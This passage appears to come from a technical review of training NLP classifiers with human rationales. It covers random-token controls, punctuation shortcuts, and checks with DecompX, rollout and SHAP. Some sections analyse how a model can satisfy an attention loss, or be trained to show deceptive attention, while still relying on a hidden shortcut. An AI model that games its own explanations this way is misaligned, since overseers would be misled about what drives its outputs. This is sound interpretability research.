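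Deng and colleagues also measured how far each deletion moved the model's hidden states toward the state it has with no evidence. On scientific claims, this measure rose from 0.427 to 0.456 over the deletions for the original Llama model and stayed at about 0.430 for the one trained on deletions. The original model's sensitivity was 47.7% and the trained model's was 92.2%, so a large difference in behaviour went with a very small difference in this measure.

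### Information in the states, and its use

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) has the most carefully controlled ablation of a hidden-state loss. In one experiment, GPT-2 reads a theorem, a candidate proof and a short written rationale, then predicts whether Lean, a program that checks proofs, will accept the proof. The hidden-state loss trains the rationale's hidden states so that a simple classifier can predict Lean's result from them.

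The classifier was right 100% of the time with this loss and 51% without it. Applying the loss to the wrong words gave 52% and using random labels gave 41%, which shows that the loss put the information where it was intended to go. But the verdicts GPT-2 wrote were right only 64% of the time.

Activation patching shows a similar split. Ananthula and Kumarappan replaced the rationale's hidden states and subtracted the effect of replacing random ones. The classifier's score moved by 4.5 with the loss and by about zero without it. GPT-2's own score for the verdict moved by 9.8 with the loss and 5.4 after ordinary training, but it moved by 10.7 when the loss was applied to the wrong words. The loss made the classifier depend on the rationale, but there is no good evidence that it did the same for the model's own output.

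A two-layer model on artificial data did better. There, patching the rationale's states after the first layer changed the model's claim in 73–89% of cases with the loss and 31% without it, so a hidden-state loss can change what an output depends on. In a third experiment, on explaining computer code, the states held the right facts 98.6% of the time while the written explanations described unrelated algorithms. Increasing the weight of the loss from 1 to 10,000 made no difference, because the loss had already fallen to almost zero in the first epoch. (Ananthula and Kumarappan had deliberately trained on mismatched explanations, so the bad prose is partly their own doing.)

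ESA-DGR computes its answer from a mixture that includes the aligned states, so its loss can affect the output more directly than was possible with the classifier in these experiments. This is a reason to expect the JSD to affect what the answer depends on, but it could do so by making the two sets of states easier to mix, without making the answer depend more on the selected words.

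## Do the accuracy gains come from the rationales?

Several research groups have reported that supervising attention with human rationales makes classifiers more accurate, especially on new kinds of text. The usual explanation is that the model learns to use the marked words. But any extra loss might make it harder for a model to memorise its training data, whichever words the loss favours. Researchers can test this by training the same model's attention on the wrong words and checking whether the gain disappears.

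### The early gains

The best-measured gains are among the smallest. Stacey and colleagues trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and averaged the results of 25 runs with different random seeds. The table shows accuracy in percent. For the last column, they shuffled the attention targets within each sentence, so the loss trained the model to attend to arbitrary words.

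| Test set | No supervision | Human rationales | Shuffled rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | 89.50 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | 78.84 |
| MNLI | 72.40 | 73.28 | 71.37 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | |

Accuracy rose about twice as much on SNLI-hard and MNLI as on ordinary SNLI. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a model gets wrong when it sees only the second sentence, and MNLI draws on other kinds of text. The gain on HANS, a set of pairs where simple grammatical rules of thumb fail, was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Accuracy didn't improve on ANLI, which people wrote to be difficult for models. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, accuracy on SNLI rose by only 0.1 points, to 92.69%.

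Gains are much larger when training data is scarce. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on film reviews with human rationales. Attention supervision raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 reviews, and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. In question answering, where the rationale is the words in the question and the passage that refer to the same thing, it raised F1 from 49.0 to 52.6 with 2,500 examples.

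Joshi and colleagues looked mainly at accuracy on text from a different source (out-of-domain accuracy). They trained on short film-review snippets, and none of their variants did significantly better on other snippets. But attention supervision with the absolute-error loss raised accuracy from 92.1% to 94.8% on restaurant reviews and from 89.8% to 96.2% on full-length film reviews. They also tested pairs of reviews, each made up of an original and a version edited to reverse its meaning. The model got both versions right in 81.3% of pairs, up from 73.9%.

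A single bad run could account for much of the six-point gain on full-length film reviews. The gain comes from three runs, and the unsupervised model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across them.

Joshi and colleagues also replaced the human rationales with lists of sentiment words, marking every listed word wherever it appeared. Accuracy was nearly as high, at 94.7% on restaurant reviews and 94.3% on full-length film reviews. So the model gained little from having someone read each text and decide which words mattered. The word lists still mark relevant words, so this doesn't show whether marking irrelevant words would also help.

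### Training on the wrong words

To rule out the possibility that any loss on the attention weights would have helped, Stacey and colleagues also trained BERT with shuffled targets. This model did worse than one trained without attention supervision on all three datasets for which they give a score. Supervision with the real targets made BERT attend much more to the first sentence of each pair, but that shift alone can't have produced the gains, because the shuffled targets would have caused it too: each sentence's targets were shuffled separately.

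Pruthi and colleagues found something similar with rationales from a model. They trained a second model to imitate a classifier's predictions on film reviews, with 10% of the words in each review marked as the rationale. Trained on 1,000 reviews, the second model agreed with the classifier on 91.5% of test reviews without rationales, 93.9% when the marked words were those the classifier attended to most, and 90.6% when they were random. Agreement fell to 82.8% when the marked words were the first tenth of every positive review and the second tenth of every negative one.

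In another test, Pruthi and colleagues randomly removed marks from the human rationales. The model's accuracy tended to fall as they removed more marks (a correlation of −0.72). This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because removing marks shortens a rationale but never adds a wrong word to it.

Earlier research on questions about images found the opposite. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examines two methods that train a model to rely on the parts of an image that people consider relevant. Training the model to rely on irrelevant parts instead gave results within 0.3% of those from the original methods.

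Herrewijnen and colleagues tested the same question on text again in March 2026, in the largest comparison so far. They describe random tokens as an unexplored baseline, which overlooks the earlier checks by Stacey's and Pruthi's teams. They trained BERT and DeBERTa with five attention losses on four datasets, using between 100 examples and the full training set. For each text, they picked as many random tokens as annotators had marked, avoiding the marked ones where possible, so the "random" models learned to attend mostly to words that annotators hadn't marked.

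Averaging BERT's F1 scores over the five losses gives the following picture for film reviews and snippets:

| Training data | No supervision | Random tokens | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 full reviews | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 200 full reviews | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 500 full reviews | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| All 1,472 full reviews | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 100 snippets | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
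| 200 snippets | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 500 snippets | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| All 6,541 snippets | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

With 500 full reviews, random tokens raised accuracy by 13 points and human rationales raised it by 15. The same models showed the same pattern out of domain on restaurant reviews, where the unsupervised model scored 0.53, the one trained with random tokens 0.74, and the one trained with human rationales 0.76.

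Human rationales are slightly ahead in almost every row, so they may have a small real advantage. It's hard to be sure, because each score comes from only three runs and individual results vary a lot. For example, with 500 full reviews, absolute error scored 0.81 with human rationales and 0.92 with random tokens, while squared error scored 0.92 with human rationales and 0.80 with random tokens.

Some of the largest gains also come from comparison with an unsupervised model that had failed to train. The unsupervised model trained on 200 snippets got an F1 of 0.37, while giving every snippet the same label gets about 0.33. Supervision of either kind usually avoided this failure, which is useful but has little to do with learning which words matter.

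### How different were the targets?

The comparison on full reviews has a weakness, because three of the five losses train the model toward nearly the same target in both conditions. These losses use Herrewijnen and colleagues' softmax targets, which give most of their weight to unmarked words in long texts. For an average full review, the human target and the random target therefore overlap by 90%.

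The attention weights suggest that even the human rationales had little effect on attention. Herrewijnen and colleagues measure how often a marked token gets more attention than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. With all the full reviews, the rate was 0.64 without supervision and between 0.63 and 0.70 with human rationales. If supervision hardly moved attention towards the rationale, we can't tell from the accuracy scores whether doing so would have helped.

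The snippets are a better test because they are so much shorter that the two targets overlap by only 56%. Human rationales also changed the model's attention a great deal, raising the same measure from 0.49 to between 0.74 and 0.83 on the full dataset. Yet the average F1 was only about one point higher than with random tokens. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that getting BERT to attend to the right words does little to improve its accuracy on ordinary data.

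Hate speech is a partial exception that deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. With 500 posts, DeBERTa scored 0.39 without supervision. Four of the five losses raised this to about 0.70 with human rationales, while random tokens gave between 0.45 and 0.64 with the same four losses. With all 14,102 posts, both kinds of target gave between 0.71 and 0.74. Human rationales seem to have helped DeBERTa learn a difficult task from few examples, and more examples made up the difference. (BERT's in-domain results on hate speech can't confirm this, because the published table repeats the snippet results digit for digit. The stance-detection test set has only 21 comments, too few to separate the methods.)

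### Why would random words help?

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that attention supervision adds noise, which makes it harder for the model to overfit (learn details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones). To test this, they shuffled the labels of the training texts. The shuffled labels had no connection to the texts, so a model could lower its training loss only by memorising which label went with which text.

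Without attention supervision, BERT began to memorise after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. Neither model memorised during the test when its attention was supervised. The loss curves looked similar whether the supervision used human rationales or random tokens.

This shows that attention supervision can slow memorisation whichever words it targets, but not that slower memorisation caused the accuracy gains on correctly labelled data. Comparing it with a standard remedy for overfitting, such as stopping training earlier, would help to settle that. Not every loss on the attention weights helps. Herrewijnen and colleagues also tried one meant to spread attention evenly over all tokens, and it did about as well as no supervision.

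The noise explanation can account for the apparent conflict with Stacey and colleagues. A model with 500 training reviews can easily memorise them, so almost anything that slows its learning may help. With 550,000 sentence pairs, overfitting is much less of a problem, and an arbitrary target mostly hinders training. Pruthi and colleagues' result is harder to explain, because random words didn't help even though the experiment used only 1,000 or 2,000 reviews. One possible reason is that their unsupervised model was already doing well, at 91.5% and 92.6%.

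### The SHAP explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues also checked whether the change in attention appears in SHAP scores. SHAP estimates how much each token contributes to a prediction by hiding tokens in different combinations. If supervision makes the model rely on the marked words, those words should have higher SHAP scores.

Training attention to match the rationales generally did not bring SHAP scores closer to them. For BERT trained on all the snippets with KL divergence, the chance that a marked token outranks an unmarked one rose from 0.49 to 0.83 when tokens were ranked by attention, but fell from 0.64 to 0.61 when they were ranked by SHAP. Across the experiments, agreement between attention and the rationales did not correlate with agreement between SHAP and the rationales. SHAP scores matched the rationales more closely when the model was more accurate, whether or not its attention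 matched them too. Ferreira and colleagues, who used other attribution methods, likewise concluded that greater reliance on the marked words doesn't seem to cause the out-of-domain gains.

The SHAP result may mean that supervision changed the attention weights without much changing what the predictions depend on, or that SHAP is too coarse to detect the change. In the next experiment, supervision clearly changed the models' predictions but the SHAP scores again hardly changed, which gives some support to the second explanation.

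### When the training data contains a shortcut

In ordinary reviews, many different words can lead a model to the right label, so it may not matter much which of them it uses. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore took 500 film reviews and altered the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of them so that it revealed the label. They changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark in positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark in negative ones. A model could then learn an altered review's label from its last character alone.

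They then tested the models on three sets of reviews. One had the same shortcut, one had ordinary punctuation, and one had the shortcut flipped, so that a positive review read "I loved it?". A model that relies entirely on punctuation gets every flipped review wrong.

Almost all the models were nearly perfect on reviews with the same shortcut, so that test couldn't reveal the problem. The other two could. The table gives F1 for one setting with each model:

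| Loss | BERT, 75% altered, ordinary punctuation: human | random | DeBERTa, 25% altered, flipped shortcut: human | random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Absolute error | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Squared error | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Attention mass | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Order loss | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Without supervision, BERT scored 0.55 in the first setting and DeBERTa scored 0.51 in the second. Supervising BERT with human rationales raised its score to around 0.8 with KL divergence, absolute error and squared error, while supervising it with random tokens barely changed its score. The choice of words to supervise clearly mattered here, unlike on ordinary data.

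Human rationales did not always give the best results. With order loss, random tokens did as well or slightly better in both settings, and both kinds of target were far better than no supervision. With attention mass, DeBERTa did worse on flipped reviews with human rationales than with no supervision. With absolute error, DeBERTa scored higher on flipped reviews with human rationales (0.73) than with random tokens (0.52), but the same models scored lower on ordinary reviews with human rationales (0.89) than with random tokens (0.94). DeBERTa's squared-error scores are identical for the two kinds of target in every setting, which looks like a copying error in the published table.

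The DeBERTa results are also very noisy. With absolute error, the mean scores over three runs were 0.73 for human rationales (standard deviation 0.24), 0.52 for random tokens (0.34) and 0.51 for the unsupervised model (0.26). The 0.21 gap between human rationales and random tokens has a standard error of about 0.24, so by itself it could easily be chance. Better evidence comes from varying $\lambda$, the weight of the attention loss, with half the reviews altered. As $\lambda$ rose, scores on flipped reviews improved more with human rationales than with random tokens.

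Even with human rationales, BERT kept using the punctuation shortcut. When 75% of the training reviews were altered, its F1 on flipped reviews was never above 0.01, although it reached 0.83 on ordinary ones. A model that ignored punctuation would score about the same on both. BERT seems to have learned to use sentiment words when the punctuation was uninformative, while still following the punctuation whenever the two disagreed.

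The random tokens never included exclamation marks or question marks, so neither they nor the human rationales trained the model to attend to the shortcut. For most of the losses, random tokens still worked less well than human rationales. This suggests that directing the model away from the shortcut isn't enough, and that it also needs to be directed towards words that predict the label without the shortcut.

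### Other models and tasks

Human rationales don't guarantee a gain, even over no supervision at all. In November 2025, Kamp and colleagues tested four small models on 14 versions of six classification tasks. BERT and ModernBERT read in both directions, while Pythia and GPT-Neo read only from left to right. The third column shows the number of gains for which a 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

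| Model | Tasks with an average gain | Consistent gains |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

In total, 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task showed consistent gains. Even these gains are tentative, because each interval comes from resampling only three runs of each model.

BERT's largest gain was in detecting arguments on topics absent from the training data, where its F1 rose by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79. On topics it had trained on, F1 rose only 1%, from 0.81 to 0.82, so supervision closed most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar topics. Rationales should help most on unfamiliar topics, because a model can no longer use the vocabulary of its training topics as a shortcut. But the other three models all got worse on the same test, by 3% to 7%.

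The largest gain for any model was 22%, for ModernBERT on hate speech. Its F1 rose from a low 0.50 to about 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT reached without supervision. Kamp and colleagues compare supervised models with unsupervised ones, not with models trained on random words, so either of these gains could be partly due to the noise effect.

They also asked whether some rationales are better to learn from than others. If the content matters, rationales with better sufficiency, meaning they are enough by themselves to predict the label, should help more. Across the six datasets, BERT tended to gain more where sufficiency was better, but the correlation (−0.49) was not significant ($p = 0.33$), and it was weak or absent for the other models. So a developer can't use sufficiency scores to predict whether a set of rationales will be worth training on.

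### When the content matters

The content of a rationale seems to matter most when the training data contains a strong shortcut and the marked words offer another way to predict the label. The planted punctuation is the clearest case, and SNLI is probably another. Its labels are partly predictable from the second sentence alone, and human rationales beat shuffled ones by 1.3 points on the examples where that shortcut fails, compared with 0.7 on the full test set. BERT's gain on unfamiliar argument topics would also fit this pattern, although nobody has yet tested random words as a control.

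The content of the rationales may also matter when a task is hard and examples are few, as with DeBERTa on 500 hate-speech posts. For an ordinary small dataset without a strong shortcut, most of the benefit seems to come from adding a second loss, and a developer could get much of it without paying annotators for rationales.

A developer whose data contains a shortcut may have trouble seeing that the rationales help. Held-out data from the same source usually contains the same shortcut, and on such data Herrewijnen and colleagues' models were nearly perfect with or without rationale supervision. Most researchers choose $\lambda$ by accuracy on such data, which gives them no reason to raise it to the level where human rationales make a difference. To see the benefit, the developer would need test examples in which the shortcut is missing or reversed, and building those requires knowing what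 the shortcut is.

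## Can a model satisfy the attention loss without relying on the rationale?

In the planted-punctuation experiment, BERT kept following the punctuation even after training on human rationales. An attention loss doesn't rule this out, because it controls which positions the top layer attends to but not what information the lower layers have stored at those positions.

### A worked example

Suppose a model reads "great!" and has to decide whether it is positive. Give the word a value $w$ of +1 for "great" and −1 for "awful", and the punctuation a value $p$ of +1 for an exclamation mark and −1 for a question mark. A lower layer writes a mixture of the two into the word's position:

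$$h = 0.2\,w + 0.8\,p$$

In the top layer, CLS then puts 90% of its attention on that position. The other 10% goes to positions that add nothing, so the score is $0.9h$. The classifier multiplies the score by 4 and converts it to a probability with the logistic function.

| Input | $h$ | Score | Probability of "positive" | Attention on the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great! | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 90% |
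| great? | −0.6 | −0.54 | 0.10 | 90% |
| awful! | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 90% |

Changing the punctuation flips the prediction, but replacing "great" with its opposite does not. If the rationale is the word alone, the KL divergence from the target is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ in all three rows, which is already low. Raising the attention on the word to 100% would reduce the loss to zero, but the model would still classify "great?" as negative.

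The share of 0.2 is not extreme. Brunner and colleagues estimate from gradients that the median token in BERT contributes 14.4% of the hidden state at its own position after the sixth of the twelve layers. Nearby tokens contribute more of the rest than distant ones, so a punctuation mark right after a word can easily be mixed into that word's hidden state. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that training could move attention away from words that a model still used.

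A global attribution method could expose the problem because it traces the mixture back to the input. It would attribute $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ to the word and $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ to the punctuation. A KL loss on these shares would be $-\ln 0.18 = 1.71$. Putting all of the top layer's attention on the word would only lower the loss to 1.61, so the model would have to change the mixture to reduce it further.

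The gradients differ in the same way. Write the top layer's attention as a matrix $A_{\text{top}}$ and the shares from the layers below as $A_{\text{low}}$. The traced attribution is their product, and a small change in the model changes it by

$$d(A_{\text{top}} A_{\text{low}}) = (dA_{\text{top}})\,A_{\text{low}} + A_{\text{top}}\,(dA_{\text{low}})$$

The first term changes which positions the top layer attends to, and the second changes what the lower layers mix into each position. A loss on top-layer attention alone lacks the second term. Its gradients reach the lower layers, but only to change which positions the top layer attends to. Ferreira and colleagues use a version of this argument to explain why they expected global supervision to constrain a model more.

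### Supervising a single layer

Their experiments ask whether trained models really behave like the one in the example. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT that accepts long texts, on 6,920 film-review snippets from a dataset called SST-2, and repeated each setup with 15 random seeds. The auxiliary loss supervised one of three attribution methods:

- top-layer attention from CLS, averaged over the heads, which is local;
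- attention rollout, which is global;
- input-times-gradient, also global, which multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector.

After training, each word's importance was scored with the method the loss had supervised and with several it had not. If the model now depends more on the marked words, the other methods should also give those words higher scores.

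The most thorough of these checks is DecompX, which Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, designed to fix a weakness in rollout. Rollout reduces each token's influence on a position to a single number, although the influence is really a vector that can point in any direction. DecompX keeps the vectors. It splits every hidden state into one piece per input token,

$$h_i = \sum_k h_{i \leftarrow k}$$

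and carries the pieces separately through every layer, including the feed-forward networks that rollout ignores. In the worked example, it would split the state of 1.0 at "great" into 0.2 from the word and 0.8 from the exclamation mark. One version stops at the last layer. The other continues through the classification head and gives each token a signed score for or against a label. Another check, ALTI, also works with vectors inside each layer but combines the layers in much the same way as rollout.

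The table gives the AUC on held-out snippets. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking scores 50.

| Supervised method | Attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX with classifier | DecompX without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
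| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Input-times-gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |

Supervising attention raised its AUC from 35.6, which is worse than chance, to 78.6. The AUCs of both versions of DecompX, rollout and input-times-gradient stayed the same. Ferreira and colleagues found that the match with the rationales improved only in the top layer, which the loss supervised. They also compared how each method ranked the words before and after supervision, using the disagreement between unsupervised models with different seeds as a baseline. Only the rankings by attention clearly changed.

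The only contrary result is ALTI's rise from 59.0 to 64.5, but ALTI is not fully independent of the loss because its calculation uses the top layer's attention weights. When the model was trained on the attention loss alone, without learning to classify, ALTI rose to 78.2 while DecompX without the classifier fell to 53.0. Some of the rise to 64.5 therefore probably comes from the supervised attention weights themselves.

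The last two rows show a different failure, in which supervising rollout or input-times-gradient hardly changed even the supervised scores. The size of the losses helps explain why. A model trained only to match the rationales got its rollout loss down to 0.032, while the model that also had to classify stopped at 0.064. With $\lambda = 1$, closing that gap would have reduced the total loss by just 0.032, so any larger increase in classification loss would have outweighed it. Ferreira and colleagues considered only three values of $\lambda$, from 0.6 to 1.4, and chose among them by classification loss.

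In a separate experiment, they raised $\lambda$ as high as 100. The alignment loss eventually reached its minimum for both attention and rollout, but the classification loss rose in both cases. It rose less for attention, as one would expect if the model can match the rationales in the top layer without changing most of its computation.

### Forcing a close match

To see what happens when a model must match the rationales closely, the same researchers switched to the constrained training described earlier, in which $\lambda$ keeps rising while the alignment loss is above a set limit. The validation limit was the average minimum that models reached when trained on the alignment loss alone, and the training limit was about 1.5 times the average minimum on the training data. For rollout, the two limits were 0.031 and 0.030. From each run, they kept the version with the lowest classification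 loss among those whose validation alignment loss was within 10% of the limit. None of the earlier models, trained with a fixed $\lambda$, would have met this alignment requirement.

| Constrained method | Attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX with classifier | DecompX without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
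| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Input-times-gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

Constraining attention raised its AUC close to 89.0, the maximum this model reached when it was trained only to match the rationales, but DecompX still didn't improve. A weak attention loss therefore can't fully explain the earlier result. Constraining rollout changed the scores in every column. DecompX without the classifier rose from 57.5 to 81.3, although the loss didn't use it.

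The attention loss is easier to satisfy than it sounds because Ferreira and colleagues, following Joshi and colleagues, multiply the attention weights by 100 and apply another softmax before comparing them with the target. Suppose a snippet has 25 tokens, 5 of them marked, and each marked token gets 0.06 of the attention while each unmarked one gets 0.035. The marked tokens get only 30% of the attention in total, but their share rises to 75% after the extra softmax, because multiplying by 100 widens the gap between the weights to 2.5, which the softmax turns into a ratio of about 12. A loss on the raw weights would be harder to satisfy. It might have had more effect on the other methods, although the worked example shows that a model can put 100% of its attention on the marked tokens without relying on them.

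### The cost in classification

The models that changed most under DecompX were worse classifiers. The table shows average F1 on the SST-2 test set and on four kinds of review the models were not trained on.

| Training | SST-2 test | Full film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention, fixed $\lambda$ | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
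| Rollout, fixed $\lambda$ | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Input-times-gradient, fixed $\lambda$ | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Attention, constrained | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, constrained | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Input-times-gradient, constrained | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

Ordinary attention supervision gave slightly better averages on all four unfamiliar datasets. The largest gain, 2.1 points on full film reviews, is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Much of that gain comes from avoiding bad runs, since the standard deviation between seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4. DecompX scores didn't change in these models, so these results give no evidence that greater reliance on the rationale caused the gains.

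Constrained rollout lost 3.3 points on the SST-2 test set and between 1.5 and 2.5 elsewhere. With 15 seeds, these drops are well outside the noise except on full film reviews. Constrained input-times-gradient did far worse, losing 15 points on full film reviews, where its standard deviation was also 15. With this method, only about one seed in three reduced both training losses, so the researchers trained extra models until they had 15 that did. The averages exclude the failed runs, so a developer trying this method could expect even worse results.

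Ferreira and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the link between this kind of supervision and reliance on plausible words. They say local supervision can be "hacked", meaning that the model reduces the loss in the supervised layer but keeps relying on much the same words. Supervising a global method under a tight limit does change what the model relies on, but it makes classification worse. Neither F1 on familiar snippets nor the match between attributions and rationales predicted which individual runs did well on unfamiliar reviews, even when they measured the match on the unfamiliar reviews themselves.

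The first part of that conclusion seems solid for this model. The second part is harder to interpret, because the experiments don't show that relying on the rationale made the models worse.

Constrained rollout lost more performance on familiar snippets than on any of the unfamiliar datasets. If reliance on the rationale specifically harmed generalisation, we would expect larger losses on the unfamiliar datasets. The constrained models look more like generally weaker classifiers.

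Constraining input-times-gradient changed the model's reliance much less than constraining rollout, the other global method (64.8 against 81.3, measured by DecompX without the classifier), but it reduced accuracy on unfamiliar reviews far more. The drop in accuracy seems to depend heavily on which attribution method the loss constrains, and perhaps on how hard that method is to optimise.

The constraint also requires more than reliance on the rationale, because the rollout target is the same for every marked word. A model that drew all its evidence from the rationale but relied twice as much on "superb" as on "loved" would still miss the target. Meeting such a strict target may reduce accuracy in ways that a looser preference for marked words would not. Testing a limit between 0.032 and 0.064 would have been informative, since it might have changed the DecompX results with a smaller loss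 of accuracy.

The change in reliance carried over only partly to new text. On 50 Yelp reviews for which the researchers prepared rationales, constrained rollout raised DecompX without the classifier from 60.3 to 67.9, less than a third of the gain on film snippets. F1 is imprecise on so few reviews, because each one changes it by about two points. A model that learned to rely on the marked words in film snippets may not recognise the equivalent words in a restaurant review.

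### How good are the checks?

The case against attention supervision depends on attribution methods, and they make approximations too. Rollout assumes that half of every hidden state comes unchanged from the layer below:

$$A = 0.5\,W_{\text{att}} + 0.5\,I$$

where $W_{\text{att}}$ holds the attention weights and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the worked example, a single lower layer made the state at "great" 20% word and 80% punctuation. Rollout would credit the word with at least 50%, whatever the attention weights were. A model could exploit this by giving the punctuation a large value vector instead of a large attention weight. Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise caution because of the number of simplifying assumptions in the method. In the experiments with constrained rollout, DecompX rose as well, so the models probably weren't relying mainly on this loophole.

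DecompX has to approximate the feed-forward networks because their activation functions are not linear. It replaces each function with a straight line through zero and the point the model reached. Suppose an activation function turns negative numbers into zero, and its input is 2 from "superb" plus −3 from "thin". The total is −1 and the output is 0, so the line is flat and DecompX gives neither word any credit. Without "thin", the output would have been 2. So even though the pieces always add up to the right total, you can't always use them to predict what would happen if you removed one.

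Gradients have a different problem because they describe tiny changes around an input, while a shortcut usually changes by a jump. Let $y$ be 0 for a question mark and 1 for an exclamation mark, and suppose the output contains the term $3y^2 - 2y^3$. Its slope is $6y - 6y^2$, which is zero at both $y = 0$ and $y = 1$. A penalty on the gradient for punctuation would therefore be zero on every training example, even though swapping one mark for the other would change the output by 1.

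Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, show the same thing in a small neural network with two input features. With gradient supervision, the boundary between the classes didn't vary with the shortcut at the training points, but it curved with the shortcut between them. They also analyse a family of regression functions mathematically and conclude that zero gradients at the training points protect against a shortcut only if the function is very smooth. Forcing a network to be that smooth can make it less accurate. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, instead penalise the largest gradient they can find in a region around each example. They report 20% fewer misclassifications than the best earlier methods. Their approach could make gradients a better target for training, and their result suggests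 that the poor results with input-times-gradient shouldn't count against global supervision in general.

Attribution methods can also miss part of a real improvement. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Test accuracy was 78.9% without supervision, compared with 98.8% for a model that had never seen the squares. Penalising gradients in the corners raised accuracy to 98.8%, so the shortcut now barely affected it, but LIME still highlighted 32% of the shortcut area, down from 60%.

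Another method in the same study rewards the model for highlighting the digit, which is closer to training on rationales. It raised accuracy to 96.6%, but the share of the shortcut area highlighted by GradCAM, the attribution method used in training, also rose from 39% to 47%. On a harder version with pictures of clothing, accuracy stayed at 58%.

An unchanged attribution score is therefore weak evidence that a model's reliance hasn't changed. SHAP scores also hardly changed in Herrewijnen and colleagues' punctuation experiment, even where supervision clearly changed the predictions. The DecompX result is more convincing because DecompX rose by 24 points on the same data with constrained rollout. It can thus detect a large change in this model, and attention supervision evidently didn't cause one, though it could still have caused a small one.

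The comparison covers one model and one task. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge both limits but think other tasks are unlikely to give different results. That may be true of the basic mechanism, since every transformer mixes information between positions before the top layer. The size of the effects may vary more, since the gains from attention supervision differed considerably between the four models that Kamp and colleagues tested. SST-2 snippets are also short, at about 25 tokens, and offer no known shortcut as strong as the planted punctuation, so little in the data would have led the model to stop using the words it already used.

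A more direct test would change the input. Ferreira and colleagues measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and DecompX and ALTI scored best, but they used only the unsupervised model, to decide which attribution methods to trust. Running those tests on the supervised models, or flipping an unmarked shortcut as in "great?", would show whether supervision had changed what the predictions depend on, without first having to trust an attribution method.

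## What is measured when supervised attention is reported to be more faithful?

Deleting words from the input tests faithfulness more directly than consulting another attribution method, and several papers that train attention report better scores on such tests. Much of the apparent conflict with the DecompX experiments comes from differences in which words the researchers deleted and which model they tested.

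### Two ways to improve the same score

Suppose an ordinary classifier gives our film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and its attention highlights "film" and "plot". Given only those two words, it outputs 0.50, so sufficiency is 0.40. After attention supervision, the classifier still outputs 0.90 for the whole review, but its attention now highlights "superb" and "loved". Given only those two words, it outputs 0.86, so sufficiency improves to 0.04.

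The classifier may have relied on "superb" and "loved" from the start, with its attention pointing elsewhere. To find out, give those two words to the *ordinary* classifier. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be sufficiency on the ordinary and the supervised classifier, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the words each of them highlights. The improvement then splits into two parts:

$$S_0(r_0) - S_1(r_1) = \underbrace{[\,S_0(r_0) - S_0(r_1)\,]}_{\text{better words}} + \underbrace{[\,S_0(r_1) - S_1(r_1)\,]}_{\text{changed model}}$$

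If the ordinary classifier also outputs 0.86 for "superb" and "loved", the whole improvement of 0.36 comes from better words. If it outputs 0.55, only 0.05 comes from better words and 0.31 from a change in the model.

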